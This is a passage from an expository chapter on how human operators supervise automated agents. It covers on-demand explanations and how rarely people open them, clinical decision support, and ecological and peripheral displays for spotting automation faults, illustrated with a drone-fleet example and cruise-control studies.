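If she stops guiding the drone beside the school to question drone 4, she interrupts her own work. Morgan and colleagues summarize earlier research showing that interrupted people tend to forget things they meant to do, take time to resume, work more slowly and make more mistakes. These effects are worse when people were holding a lot in mind, and some studies find they are also worse when both tasks use the same mental resources, as handling two drones on one map would.

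While she waits for the reply, she must either watch for it and neglect the drone beside the school, or go back to that drone and be interrupted again when the answer arrives. The earlier total of 75 seconds does not include the time lost in switching away and back.

Asking does have an advantage, because the operator chooses the moment. Morgan and colleagues cite work by McFarlane (2002) in which people performed better when they had some control over when to switch to an interrupting task than when they had to switch immediately. The operator can finish a difficult manoeuvre before she types her question, whereas a message arrives when the software sends it. This control helps most when she has plenty of time. With only three minutes for drone 4, waiting for a convenient moment may use them all.

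### If asking were nearly free

Designers can make asking a question take much less time and attention than clicking through logs. An operator who can say "why is drone 4 over there?" and hear a reply doesn't have to find the right menu or type, and she can keep her eyes on another drone. Of the five steps, speech or a good chat system shortens forming the request, making it and watching for the response. She still has to decide what she needs to know and make sense of the answer. A spoken answer may take longer to understand than a written one, since she can't skim it. The five steps come from a study in which people questioned the robot by text chat.

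If speech cut access from 45 to 20 seconds, the pull route in the three-minute case would take 220 seconds instead of 245, which is still too long. When noticing times vary, an instant answer raises her chance of saving the drone from 43% to 58%, compared with 89% for the label. Neither improvement shortens the 150 seconds she takes to notice that something is wrong.

The case for asking also improves only a little. A question now takes 50 seconds instead of 75, so when she is busy it is worth asking only if the chance of a fault is above 1 in 300. An ordinary detour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, so it is still not worth asking about.

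Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, came close to testing access that takes no time or attention. Students again chose between two vehicles with advice from a program that was wrong on 20% of missions. In one part of the study, they could choose on each mission whether to see how the program had scored the vehicles. The researchers deliberately added no delay or clutter as a penalty for opening these details, but across two experiments students opened them on only 41% of missions. In the second experiment, where a single click was enough, 21 of 88 students never opened them.

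The students opened the details more often on missions that seemed harder. In the first experiment, the missions whose details they opened had an average difficulty rating of 5.54 out of 10, compared with 3.86 for the others. The stakes made no reliable difference: students opened the details on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, although a mistake on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. That conflicts with the earlier finding that people check more when the risk is higher, so the benefit side of the formula has less support than the cost side.

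Students in the first experiment also reported a higher workload when they had the choice than when the program decided what to show, even though the part with the choice was half as long. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that deciding whether to look was demanding. Skipping the details probably didn't hurt the students much in this study, because those who always saw them were no better at telling good advice from bad. But when the researchers pooled this study with their earlier ones, showing more of the reasoning improved accuracy and sped up decisions.

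Questions that take little time and attention are most useful to an operator who is already suspicious. She can ask drone 4 which sensor reported the headwind, then ask drone 2 for its wind reading, and identify the faulty sensor in two exchanges. She could also tell the system in advance, when she isn't busy, to alert her whenever one drone avoids a stretch of air that another is crossing safely. That request takes her time and attention only once, and the system then warns her when drone 4 turns towards the hills, even if she hasn't noticed anything wrong.

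## How often people ask for explanations

The operator who asks drone 4 which sensor reported the headwind is using a method from the 1970s. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the conclusion followed. To apply the rules, it asked the physician questions about the patient, and the physician could type WHY before answering any question.

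*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives a sample consultation with MYCIN. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that it is trying to find the category of the organism. It lists three facts it has already established and shows the rule it is working on: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence, rated 0.8, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moves one step up the chain of reasoning and shows that the category helps to identify the organism. HOW moves down the chain. When the physician types HOW 1.3 to ask about the third fact, MYCIN names the rule behind it. For the first fact, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered. MYCIN could do this because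 it recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and whether the rule succeeded.

MYCIN's WHY command began as a debugging tool, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by the MYCIN team. Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that showing a physician the same rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN was asking. Randall Davis later changed RULE to WHY and added HOW. An essay by Gorry (1973) had also persuaded the team that experts needed to see the steps and facts behind a conclusion to correct them. MYCIN printed some intermediate conclusions about the type of infection without being asked, but the team thought of explanation mostly as a response to a specific request.

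MYCIN was unusually well suited to requests for explanation because it stopped at each question and waited. The physician had an obvious moment to type WHY, and nothing got worse while she read the reply. Drone 4, by contrast, keeps flying while its operator types. Even in MYCIN, though, users' questions caused trouble. The program kept no track of the conversation, and the team found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew.

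Almost ten years after the first work on explanation, the team surveyed 200 physicians and found that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. The survey recorded what physicians wanted a program to be able to do, but did not measure how often they would ask for explanations.

### Who opens which explanation

Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the experiments that followed, mainly on knowledge-based systems, which like MYCIN store expertise and apply it to cases. Explanations mattered to users who perceived an anomaly, wanted to learn, or needed a specific piece of knowledge to help solve the problem. But users appeared not to open explanations that took "too much" effort to get. Gregor and Benbasat recommended fitting explanations to the case at hand and either showing them automatically, where this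 is fairly unobtrusive, or putting them behind a hypertext link. Automatic display is push and a link is pull, but both take users little effort.

People who want to learn have a reason to ask for explanations even when nothing looks wrong, and beginners have more to learn. A later experiment compared 64 partners and managers in insolvency work with 82 of their junior colleagues. All used a working program to make a complex judgement. While entering information, they could open general explanations of how the program related one piece of evidence to another. After the program gave its recommendation, they could open an explanation of it. The juniors used more general explanations and more definitions, while the senior people used more explanations of the recommendation. If drone operators behave the same way, new operators will ask more about how the planning software chooses detours in general,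 and experienced ones more about why it chose a particular detour.

The insolvency professionals were also more likely to follow the program's recommendation when explanations were available, and senior professionals who used more explanations of its recommendations followed it more. This greater agreement doesn't show that their judgements improved, because a convincing reason such as "headwind over river" might raise agreement with a wrong recommendation just as well.

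Putnam, Riegel and Conati (2020), in *Toward XAI for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, counted requests more exactly. Their program teaches students an algorithm and offers a hint when a student's actions resemble those of earlier students who learned little. In a pilot with nine students, each hint came with a button for saying what kind of explanation the student wanted. The students pressed it for 51% of hints, but in 14% of those responses they said they wanted no explanation, so they wanted an explanation for about 44% of hints.

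The researchers then built the explanations and ran a study with 43 students. Seventeen never received a hint because the program classified them as learning well without one. Of the other 26 students, 20 opened at least one explanation, and they did so for an average of 76% of their hints. Including the six who opened none, the average was 58%.

These rates are high, but the conditions favoured them. The researchers had shown every student where the button was. The 20 students received only 2.7 hints each on average and nearly always opened the explanation for the first one, so novelty may explain part of the rate. They spent an average of only 66 seconds in the explanations during a session of two and a half to three hours, and nobody opened the page on how the program had ranked the hint.

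People showed much less interest in explanations of everyday software. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied products that adapt to their users and do little harm when they make mistakes. Putnam and colleagues give Google's search suggestions and iTunes Genius playlists as examples. Interviews with 21 people found that they tended to think viewing an explanation wasn't worth the effort, and that people could understand a product without one. In a follow-up study, 14 people kept a diary for two weeks and wanted an explanation in 7% of entries. They would probably have opened one even less often, since that takes more effort than wanting one.

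### Taking the prediction and leaving the reasons

People sometimes have a motive to avoid explanations. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, asked online participants, acting as loan officers, to allocate a real, interest-free $10,000 loan between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, roughly 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it when they had the option.

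Chan varied how participants earned their bonus. His preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), planned for 2,500 people, half with a bonus unrelated to loan repayment and half with a bonus paid only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, puts the bonuses at a fixed $0.50 and a conditional $1.00. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that people whose bonus depended on repayment sought predictions but avoided explanations. Altiorem's summary puts the gap between the groups in avoiding explanations at 8.8 percentage points. The Harvard page gives about 10 points for a condition that drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness.

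The explanation could reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for race or gender. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI, at some risk to their bonus. When Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even, the gap almost disappeared. So the bonus led people to avoid finding out about discrimination rather than to avoid explanations in general. An operator whose pay depends on completed deliveries has a comparable reason not to open a log that might oblige her to send a drone home, though Chan did not study supervisors.

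In Chan's second experiment, participants faced no moral conflict and only had to make accurate predictions. They considered a loan that an AI had rated high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. They said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap had caused the rating. Then they learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the rating, the rating was probably too harsh. Yet participants offered 25.6% less for it. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through the logic.

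The drone operator faces the same problem when she sees drone 2 cross the river without trouble. By the earlier calculation, she should ask drone 4 for its reason at once, but the behavior of Chan's participants suggests that she may feel she already knows enough and be less likely to ask.

### Advice that clinicians had to seek

Studies in hospitals and clinics have compared push with pull more directly, though for advice rather than the reasons behind it. Kawamoto and colleagues (2005) reviewed 70 studies of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians recommendations about a particular patient. According to *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation*, the review found that success depended on delivering the advice automatically within the clinician's normal work, at the time of the decision, by computer, and as a recommendation instead of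 just an assessment. A later review, *The effectiveness of computerized clinical guidelines in the process of care*, also found a benefit from automatic delivery.

The head-trauma project used both pull and push access. Emergency clinicians could open its decision tool before ordering a CT scan for a child, or they got a prompt to complete it when they placed the order. Clinicians who were already unsure could choose when to consult the tool, and those who hadn't thought of it were still prompted before the scan.

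Automatic delivery can also fail. *Efficiency of Clinical Decision Support Systems Improves with Experience* describes another synthesis, in which advice embedded in the workflow was associated with better results, but advice inside systems for ordering drugs and tests was associated with worse ones. The researchers attributed these worse results to alert fatigue, in which clinicians receive so many warnings that they have to ignore most of them.

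Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found that across 55 trials, clinicians used the software on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). The figure mixes push and pull, because clinicians had to open some systems themselves, while others appeared automatically and could be ignored. Kouri and colleagues examined 52 features, and automatic delivery was not one of the two that significantly predicted use. Those two were whether the developers had formally checked the patient data that the advice relied on, and whether they had addressed other obstacles to the change in practice they wanted.

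This doesn't contradict Kawamoto's review, which looked at whether care improved. It suggests that clinicians see advice that is put in front of them but don't necessarily act on it. Kouri's average also calls for caution, because only 55 of 443 otherwise eligible studies reported use, and the results of those 55 varied enormously.

### What each rate counts

| Setting | What people did | Rate | Out of |
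|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring hints, pilot, Putnam and colleagues | Pressed the explanation button | 51% | Hints delivered to 9 students |
| Tutoring hints, main study, Putnam and colleagues | Opened at least one explanation | 77% | 26 students who received hints |
| Same study | Opened the explanation for a hint | 76% on average | Hints received by the 20 students who opened any |
| Everyday software, Bunt and colleagues | Wanted an explanation | 7% | Diary entries by 14 people |
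| Loan decisions, Harvard Business School AI Institute | Chose to see the explanation | About 45% | Participants who had the option |
| Choosing a vehicle, Tatasciore and colleagues | Opened the program's scoring | 41% | Missions |
| Clinical decision support, Kouri and colleagues | Used the advice | 34.2% | Occasions when clinicians could have used it |

These settings can't safely be ranked because their rates use different denominators. Suppose each user opens the explanation for 7% of recommendations, and each choice is independent of the last. After 20 recommendations, the chance that a user has opened at least one explanation is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or 77%. A company could truthfully describe this same behaviour by reporting either that 77% of its users open explanations or that users skip 93% of them.

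Most of these figures also come from decision aids used without time pressure. The tutoring program waits for the student, the loan stays undecided until the participant chooses, and the diarists weren't supervising anything. Clinicians do work under time pressure, but only six of Kouri's 55 studies took place in emergency departments. A decision aid also shows its recommendation when the user is choosing, so the table mostly shows how often people who are already looking at a recommendation want to know more. The operator of drone 4 has to notice the detour first, so her rate of asking in time could be well below any in the table, although the higher stakes might raise it.

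### Why people leave explanations unopened

Gregor and Benbasat's review and Bunt's interviews both suggest that people don't ask for explanations because of the effort involved. Effort can't be the whole reason, because Tatasciore's students left the details closed on most missions even when opening them took a single click.

Many people see no need for an explanation. Of the six students in Putnam's study who opened no explanation, three said they weren't interested in the hints and wanted to finish the task on their own, and three said the hints needed no further explanation. Putnam and colleagues also describe an earlier study of software that suggested changes to its own interface. In that study, 60% of users appreciated the explanations, and the others found them unnecessary or common sense.

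People who trust a system have little reason to ask it for explanations, so trust is hard to separate from how often they ask. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study of what people in countries including the United States and Finland thought about automated decisions, reports related reasons for not asking. Some participants wouldn't expect a human to explain the same decision. Others thought they might not understand the explanation, or that it might come at a bad time, as it could for an operator landing a drone beside a school.

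Avoidance has the strongest experimental support, because people's choices changed when Chan varied their incentives and the content of the explanation. But it accounts for only part of the low use. Altiorem also reports the 8.8-point gap as a 19.5% increase, which implies that nearly half of the participants with a fixed bonus skipped the explanation even with no money at stake.

Temperament may also affect how much explanation people seek. Students in Putnam's study who dislike gaps in their knowledge opened more pages each time they asked for an explanation. But the study tested about a dozen traits and abilities on 20 people, so one positive result could easily be chance.

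### Whether rare use means little need

For a playlist or a search suggestion, it probably does, because the user can see whether the result is good and loses almost nothing if it isn't.

In supervision, which cases an operator asks about matters much more than how often she asks. Suppose, as before, that one detour in 1,000 comes from a fault. An operator who asks about 400 of those 1,000 detours at random has a 40% chance of asking about the faulty one. Suppose another operator asks only about the five that look suspicious given what other drones are doing, and that these include the faulty one 80% of the time. She asks 80 times less often but catches twice as many faults. Someone looking only at her usage log would think she doesn't need explanations.

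To judge an explanation facility, a designer would want separate request rates for when the agent is wrong and when it is right, which the table doesn't give. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) leaves for future work the similar question of whether people look at explanations more closely when the AI's suggestion goes against their own first choice. If they do, plausible errors will draw few requests.

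Low use of explanations also doesn't prove that designers should display everything instead. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who plan nurses' shifts saw explanations beside an AI's advice without having to ask. They welcomed the explanations, and several linked them to greater trust, but the explanations did not significantly change how much of the advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that attention moved to the explanation and away from the shift plan they were deciding about. The researchers suspect that reading the explanation had replaced checking the plan. Similarly, an operator could read a map label such as "headwind over river" when she should be looking at drone 2.

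When people need explanations also depends on who leads the task. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (2022), a literature review, concludes that users of AI drawing tools need information on demand because they lead the work, while people in self-driving cars need explanations automatically and promptly because they have to decide quickly. In most areas the review favours an automatic explanation with further detail on request. The drone operator is closer to the person in the car, since the software chooses the route and she has minutes to object.

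### The value of being able to ask

Explanations may be worth offering even if people seldom ask for them. Eiband, Schneider and Buschek (2018), in *Normative vs Pragmatic*, point out that most people don't understand how their cars work but could in principle find out, especially when something goes wrong. They ask whether having the option of an explanation might matter more than its design, and might by itself strengthen trust. What they call the normative view starts from a person's right to an explanation, so a detailed account on a separate help page would be enough, and its presence would create "background trust". The same page would fail on the pragmatic view, which starts from effective use, because very few people would ever open it. This is a position paper without data, and they think designers can combine the two views.

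The normative view is persuasive for people subject to a decision. A participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* said that you need the explanation to appeal. One appeal may justify providing explanations that a thousand other people never read. Physicians also have a claim to a program's reasons, even if they don't check them each time, because, as the MYCIN team noted, they bear moral and legal responsibility for acting on its advice.

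Background trust could do harm in an operator's case. If knowing she can always ask makes her more comfortable with the drones, she may watch them less closely. The insolvency professionals were more willing to follow a program that offered explanations, which is a hint in this direction, although some of them also read the explanations.

Being able to ask for an explanation can also expose people to more blame if they don't ask. Chan let other participants reduce the bonuses of loan officers who had accepted biased recommendations, and according to Altiorem the penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had influenced the AI. An operator who never opened drone 4's log might also be blamed more after a crash, even if she had no reason to suspect the detour while the drone could still get home.

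After the crash, though, investigators will read the log. They have no time limit, so they can ask every question the operator didn't, and they may find the faulty sensor before it sends another drone around the hills.

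## Ecological and peripheral displays of automation state

An operator can find drone 4's faulty wind sensor before the crash, because the drone's measurements of airspeed, ground speed and wind contradict one another from the moment the sensor fails. Ecological interface design is a method of displaying such measurements so that an operator can see the contradiction without asking, even if the software has diagnosed nothing. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets out the theory behind it. The method grew out of safety research on nuclear plants at Denmark's Risø laboratory, and its name refers to ecological psychology, which studies how people and animals perceive and act in their surroundings.

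### Faults nobody foresaw

Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish three kinds of events. Operators see familiar events often and have learned to handle them. Designers have provided a procedure or an automatic response for events that are rare but anticipated. Unanticipated events surprise both operators and designers, so the operator has to improvise. Risø researchers reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air accidents and found that the errors behind them arose in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated.

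Designers usually choose what to display by listing possible faults and working out what an operator needs to diagnose each one, which leaves out any fault not on the list. Vicente and Rasmussen start from how the system behaves when nothing is wrong. A working system obeys constraints, which are relationships between quantities that must hold because of the laws of nature or how the system was built. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so it can be detected by finding the broken constraint. Nobody knows in advance which one will break, so the display has to cover every constraint that matters to the system's goals and include all the quantities in each.

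### From purpose down to parts

The designer begins by describing the whole system at several levels, from its purpose down to the location of its parts. Each level provides the means of achieving the one above it. Vicente and Rasmussen call this description an abstraction hierarchy and give five levels for process plants. The drone column is an invented analysis in the same style.

| Level | What it describes | For a delivery drone |
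|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Deliver the parcel and land safely |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Battery charge against the energy the route needs; speed through the air, wind and speed over the ground |
| Generalized function | The basic functions | Propulsion, navigation, wind measurement |
| Physical function | The components and their connections | Motors, battery, wind sensor, satellite receiver |
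| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | The drone's position on the map |

The levels also help people search for a fault. Someone repairing a television can first identify the function that has failed, such as the power supply, and then look only at the components that serve it.

Next, the designer finds the relationships that tie the quantities together. For the drone, one is an energy balance:

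charge left ≥ distance left × charge used per kilometre

Suppose drone 4 has 40% of its charge left, uses 3.5% per kilometre and has 14 kilometres to go around the hills. It needs 49%, so the route breaks the constraint. Another relationship concerns speed:

speed through the air − headwind = speed over the ground

Just before the turn, drone 4 moves through the air at 18 metres per second and its sensor reports a headwind of 12. Its ground speed should therefore be 6 metres per second, but the satellite receiver shows 18.

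Finally, the designer draws each relationship so that breaking it changes a shape. The map could show the planned route as a thick line that ends where the battery would run out, which for Drone 4 is about 2.6 kilometres short of its landing pad. For the wind, a small figure could show a bar 18 units long, a second bar running 12 units back from the end of the first, and a third bar for the speed over the ground. The second and third bars would end at the same place when the readings agree, but Drone 4's would end 12 units apart.

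In the earlier versions of this example, the label on the map and the answer to the operator's question both repeated the false headwind. The bars use the same false reading but show it beside two others, and the three are inconsistent. The bars don't show which reading is wrong, but she can check drone 2, whose bars meet over the same river with almost no wind. She still has to look, and Vicente and Rasmussen concede that making information available does not guarantee that anyone attends to it or interprets it correctly.

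### Skills, rules and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to show, and Rasmussen's three levels of control guide how to draw it. In skill-based control, a practised person responds to continuous signals with smooth, automatic movements, as a musician does. In rule-based control, a familiar cue triggers a known action. In knowledge-based control, the person reasons from an understanding of how the system works, which is slow and effortful but the only way to deal with something new.

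Vicente and Rasmussen want an interface that supports all three levels without ever forcing people to reason harder than the task requires. They give a principle for each. For skill, operators should be able to act directly on the display, for example by dragging a drone's route to a new place. For rules, every constraint should have its own consistent visual cue, such as a route line that stops short of the pad. For knowledge, the display should show the hierarchy, so that an operator facing something new can reason from it instead of holding the whole system in her head.

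The second principle addresses a trap that contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Operators judged how much cooling water the reactor had by the water level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This rule usually worked, but it failed once the cooling water had begun to boil and steam had formed in the system. Operators then believed the vessel held plenty of water when it was mostly full of steam. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the control room should have let operators see directly that the water had reached boiling conditions. Operators responding to such a cue would still be following a simple rule, but the rule would stay valid in unfamiliar situations because the cue comes from the physics.

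Ecological displays favour cues that people can see at a glance because perception is fast and its mistakes tend to be small. In an experiment by Brunswik, people judged an object's size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who calculated got exactly the right answer, but their answers varied more than ten times as much. People also rely on what they can see even when it serves them badly. Hollnagel found that control engineers running a simulated process often treated it as though it had the structure drawn on the screen, although the drawing did not fully represent the process.

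### Diagnosing faults in a simulated process

Vicente and Rasmussen report an early test of their third principle with DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), a simulated system of heated water. They compared two interfaces. One showed only the component settings and the goal variables, which are the quantities the operator must keep on target. The other also showed the higher levels of the hierarchy. For a tank, such a level would include a mass balance, in which inflow minus outflow must equal the change in the tank's contents.

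Novices and people with a theoretical understanding of the process watched recorded sequences of 25 to 30 seconds. In some the system worked normally, in some it had one fault, and in others its behaviour disobeyed the laws of physics. After each sequence, the participants recalled the final values and diagnosed the system's state. The experimenters gave them no diagnostic training, feedback or list of possible faults, because they wanted to see how people handled unfamiliar situations.

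Diagnosis was better with the fuller interface, but mainly among experts. People who remembered the functional variables well also diagnosed well, whereas memory for component settings had no significant link with diagnosis. Memory was worse for physically impossible sequences than for meaningful ones, although the fuller interface looked the same in both. Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the interface helped because it matched what experts already understood about the process. They leave open whether novices would gain as much after long practice.

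The experiment tests only part of a supervisor's job. The participants knew that each sequence might contain a fault and had nothing else to watch, so the experiment shows that a good picture helps people understand a fault once they are looking for one. Driving is a harder test because drivers have to keep their eyes on the road.

### Drawing the limits of a cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead. It brakes only up to a fixed limit, and its radar can lose the vehicle ahead in heavy rain. Drivers often misjudge these limits. In a study by Nilsson (1995), drivers approaching a stopped queue did not intervene because they believed the system could cope. They could see the queue but not how close the system was to its limits.

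Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visibile*, used the ecological method to provide that view. Their analysis of the driving task produced three quantities:

- headway = gap ÷ own speed, the time the driver would take to reach the spot where the car ahead is now
- closing speed = own speed − speed of the car ahead
- time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A single yellow shape on a small dashboard screen combined all three. Headway set its vertical position, so the shape sank as the driver got closer to the car ahead. Closing speed set its width. Its height followed the inverse of the time to collision, so it grew increasingly fast as a collision approached. While the driver was catching up or keeping pace, the shape was a triangle like a yield sign. When the car ahead pulled away, it became a trapezoid. Fixed dashed lines marked the limits. One near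 the bottom marked a headway of about 1.5 seconds. When the shape grew past two slanting lines, the cruise control had reached its maximum braking of 0.28 g, a third of what the car's brakes could do.

An invented example shows how the shape behaves. Two cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 37.5 metres apart. The car ahead brakes hard, slowing by 6 metres per second every second. The cruise control in the car behind immediately brakes at its limit, slowing that car by 2.75 metres per second every second.

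| Time | Gap | Headway | Closing speed | Time to collision | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 37.5 m | 1.50 s | 0 m/s | None | Small triangle at the lower dashed line |
| 1 s | 35.9 m | 1.61 s | 3.25 m/s | 11.0 s | Slightly higher, starting to grow |
| 2 s | 31.0 m | 1.59 s | 6.5 m/s | 4.8 s | Taller and wider |
| 3 s | 22.9 m | 1.37 s | 9.75 m/s | 2.3 s | Much larger, and below the dashed line |

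For the first two seconds, the headway is longer than at the start because the driver's own car is slowing too. A gauge that showed only headway would therefore look reassuring until the third second. The growing triangle shows the danger earlier, while the driver can still add the remaining two thirds of the car's braking power.

### What drivers did with the shape

Twenty-four drivers each completed four 20-minute drives in a simulator, two with the cruise control available and two without. Some drivers had the shape on the dashboard throughout, including when they drove manually, and the others had no display. Seppelt and Lee pointed out the two shapes and the dashed lines but didn't explain what the lines meant or which quantities moved the shape. While driving, the participants listened to restaurant descriptions and answered questions about them.

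In some drives, dense traffic made the car ahead brake too hard for the cruise control to match. Each of these drives had up to 44 such episodes, ranging from barely noticeable to clearly threatening. In the worst episodes, a driver who did nothing would come within about 3.5 seconds of a collision.

Drivers without the display braked later as the episodes became more severe. Those with it braked sooner and reacted about as quickly whatever the severity, usually while still about 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead. They also braked more often and had no collisions, while the other group had five. The difference is statistically significant, but five collisions among so few drivers is limited evidence.

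The display also seemed to leave drivers more attention for other things. In the drives with rain, they answered the restaurant questions after an average of 2.86 seconds with the display and 4.06 seconds without it, and were no less accurate with it. The gap was similar in traffic but just missed statistical significance. In manual driving, their headway when they braked varied less with the display, so the display helped them with driving as well as with supervising the automation.

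Across both kinds of drive, however, the display made no significant difference to the share of takeovers that were safe. Seppelt and Lee sorted 163 takeovers into eight groups by speeds, distances and pedal movements. In the traffic drives, 34 of the 49 takeovers by drivers with the display fell into groups that the researchers classed as unsafe, compared with 31 of 40 without it. One group contained ten early takeovers in traffic, before the worst braking, and drivers with the display made eight of them. The display made drivers' late reactions faster, but only occasionally led them to take over early.

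Seppelt and Lee discuss other limits of the experiment. They told participants to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds, so any departure from it stood out. Forty-four failures in 20 minutes is also far more than any real driver meets. They suspect this made the display look less useful than it is, because drivers whose cruise control rarely fails rely on it more and would gain more from the display. That is possible, but those drivers would also have less reason to glance at the dashboard.

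### Continuous feedback against warnings

The drivers without the display had no substitute for it, so the experiment couldn't show whether a simple alarm would have worked as well. Seppelt and Lee contrasted their approach with "display by exception", in which the driver sees information only when the automation fails. Supporters of display by exception argue that continuous information about a system that usually works distracts people from the road.

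*Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) compared discrete warnings with continuous information about how close cruise control was to its limits, using a simulator and 48 drivers. In the first of two experiments, drivers with continuous information used the cruise control more appropriately, took over more often before a failure became urgent and understood the system better. The second experiment compared visual, sound and combined displays, and the combined display worked best. Seppelt and Lee explain the first result by arguing that drivers learn from a warning that the system has failed, but not how close it has been coming to its limit.

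A warning prompts the driver to respond when the automation reaches its limit. If she looks at it, a continuous display can prompt her earlier and give her more time. It also lets her learn how the shape moves in hundreds of harmless situations before a dangerous one. Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, makes the wider argument that feedback should help drivers understand the automation's purpose, process and performance, so that they trust it only as far as it deserves.

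Other driving research gives partial support. *Enhancing Driver Car Following Performance with a Distance and Acceleration Display* reports that a continuous display of distance and acceleration helped drivers match the movements of the car ahead more closely, by responding more strongly to changes in distance, relative speed and acceleration. On a scale from one (complete disagreement) to ten, drivers' average agreement was 4.0 that the display distracted them and 2.9 that it provided too much information.

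The form of a display matters as well as its continuity. U.S. DOT's *Exercise Caution When Incorporating Numeric Values into Visual Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2025), a summary of another simulator study posted in November 2025, bases its advice on participants' feedback on an adaptive system of warnings and monitoring. The advice is consistent with the ecological preference for shapes over numbers that people must read and compare. But the study examined whether drivers accepted the system, not whether they intervened sooner.

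Designers can't settle a display's form by analysis alone. Lee, Hoffman and colleagues note in *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems* that ecological interface design can suggest promising new displays but can't predict how drivers will perceive them, so they compared three such displays with a traditional one in two experiments.

### Cues that need no direct look

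The cruise control shape sat about 8 degrees to the side of the driver's line of sight and 11 degrees below it. People see fine detail only in a small area at the centre of their gaze, so a driver watching the road could not have read a number there. She could still notice a yellow patch growing, because peripheral vision is good at picking up movement and changes in brightness.

Cockpit designers have made little use of peripheral vision, and rely mostly on small mode codes that pilots often overlook. In one flight-simulator experiment, pilots had to notice changes that the automation made on its own, using either the usual indications or one of two peripheral displays. With either peripheral display, they detected more of the changes and responded faster than with the usual indications, and their other visual tasks suffered no more.

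An operator has to look at an ordinary continuous display to learn anything from it, but she can notice a peripheral cue while looking elsewhere. In the SEEV model of where people look, the cue raises salience and cuts effort almost to nothing. For the drone operator, the edge of the screen could brighten on the side where a drone had left its planned route, and she would notice while watching the drone beside the school. The cue would not tell her what was wrong, so she would still need to check the bars or ask a question.

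Touch also reaches people wherever they are looking, and designers can build vibration into a seat, a wristband or a control stick. Like peripheral vision, touch can convey only a few distinct features, such as how fast the vibration pulses. A wristband could plausibly pulse faster as a drone's battery margin shrinks, but not explain a detour.

Sound can convey a changing quantity continuously. A pulse oximeter, the clip-on device that measures oxygen in a patient's blood, usually beeps with each heartbeat, and the pitch falls as the oxygen level falls. An anaesthetist who is preparing a syringe can therefore hear the patient getting worse before the oxygen level is low enough to trigger an alarm. The beep makes a good ambient display because people soon stop noticing a steady pitch but notice when it falls.

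Sound is harder to tolerate in a vehicle. Truck drivers who heard continuous sounds for the status of their cruise control and their headway did not find them useful. They preferred a silent cabin and disliked the idea of constant extra sound. This conflicts with the 2019 simulator result, in which the combination of sight and sound worked best. But a display can improve performance during a simulator session and still annoy a professional driver so much that he turns it off on a long drive.

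### When channels fill up

These cues work partly because they use a channel that the main task leaves free. In flight simulations, pilots made far fewer errors on listening tasks when an interrupting instruction from air traffic control arrived as text than when they heard it. The shape in the cruise control experiment had the same advantage, because drivers saw it while their second task used only hearing and speech. Seppelt and Lee say that this task did not directly interfere with looking at the display. The shape might have helped less if drivers had also been reading road signs.

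The free capacity also runs out as the number of agents grows. One falling tone is easy to follow, but with six, the drone operator would have to work out which drone each belonged to. If each drone could signal three states by vibration, she would need to tell 18 patterns apart while guiding another aircraft. Six sets of wind bars and six route lines might fit on a map, but sixty of each would not, and she would again have to choose which drones to look at.

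A designer could combine the channels by giving the whole fleet a single peripheral cue and leaving the detail in the figures. The software would then have to decide which drone should trigger the cue, a judgement that ecological design tries to leave to the operator. But the rule could be simple for a broken constraint, since the software only has to measure the gap between the ends of the bars and need not identify the cause.

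### When the picture is wrong

A constraint display can be no more accurate than its sensor data. In Seppelt and Lee's rain drives, the simulated radar sometimes lost the car ahead for up to 5.27 seconds. The cruise control then behaved as though the road were empty and sped up to 55 miles per hour. The shape on the display used the same radar data, so it froze in its last position and jumped to the correct one when the signal returned. While the car accelerated towards the vehicle in front, the display showed a steady gap.

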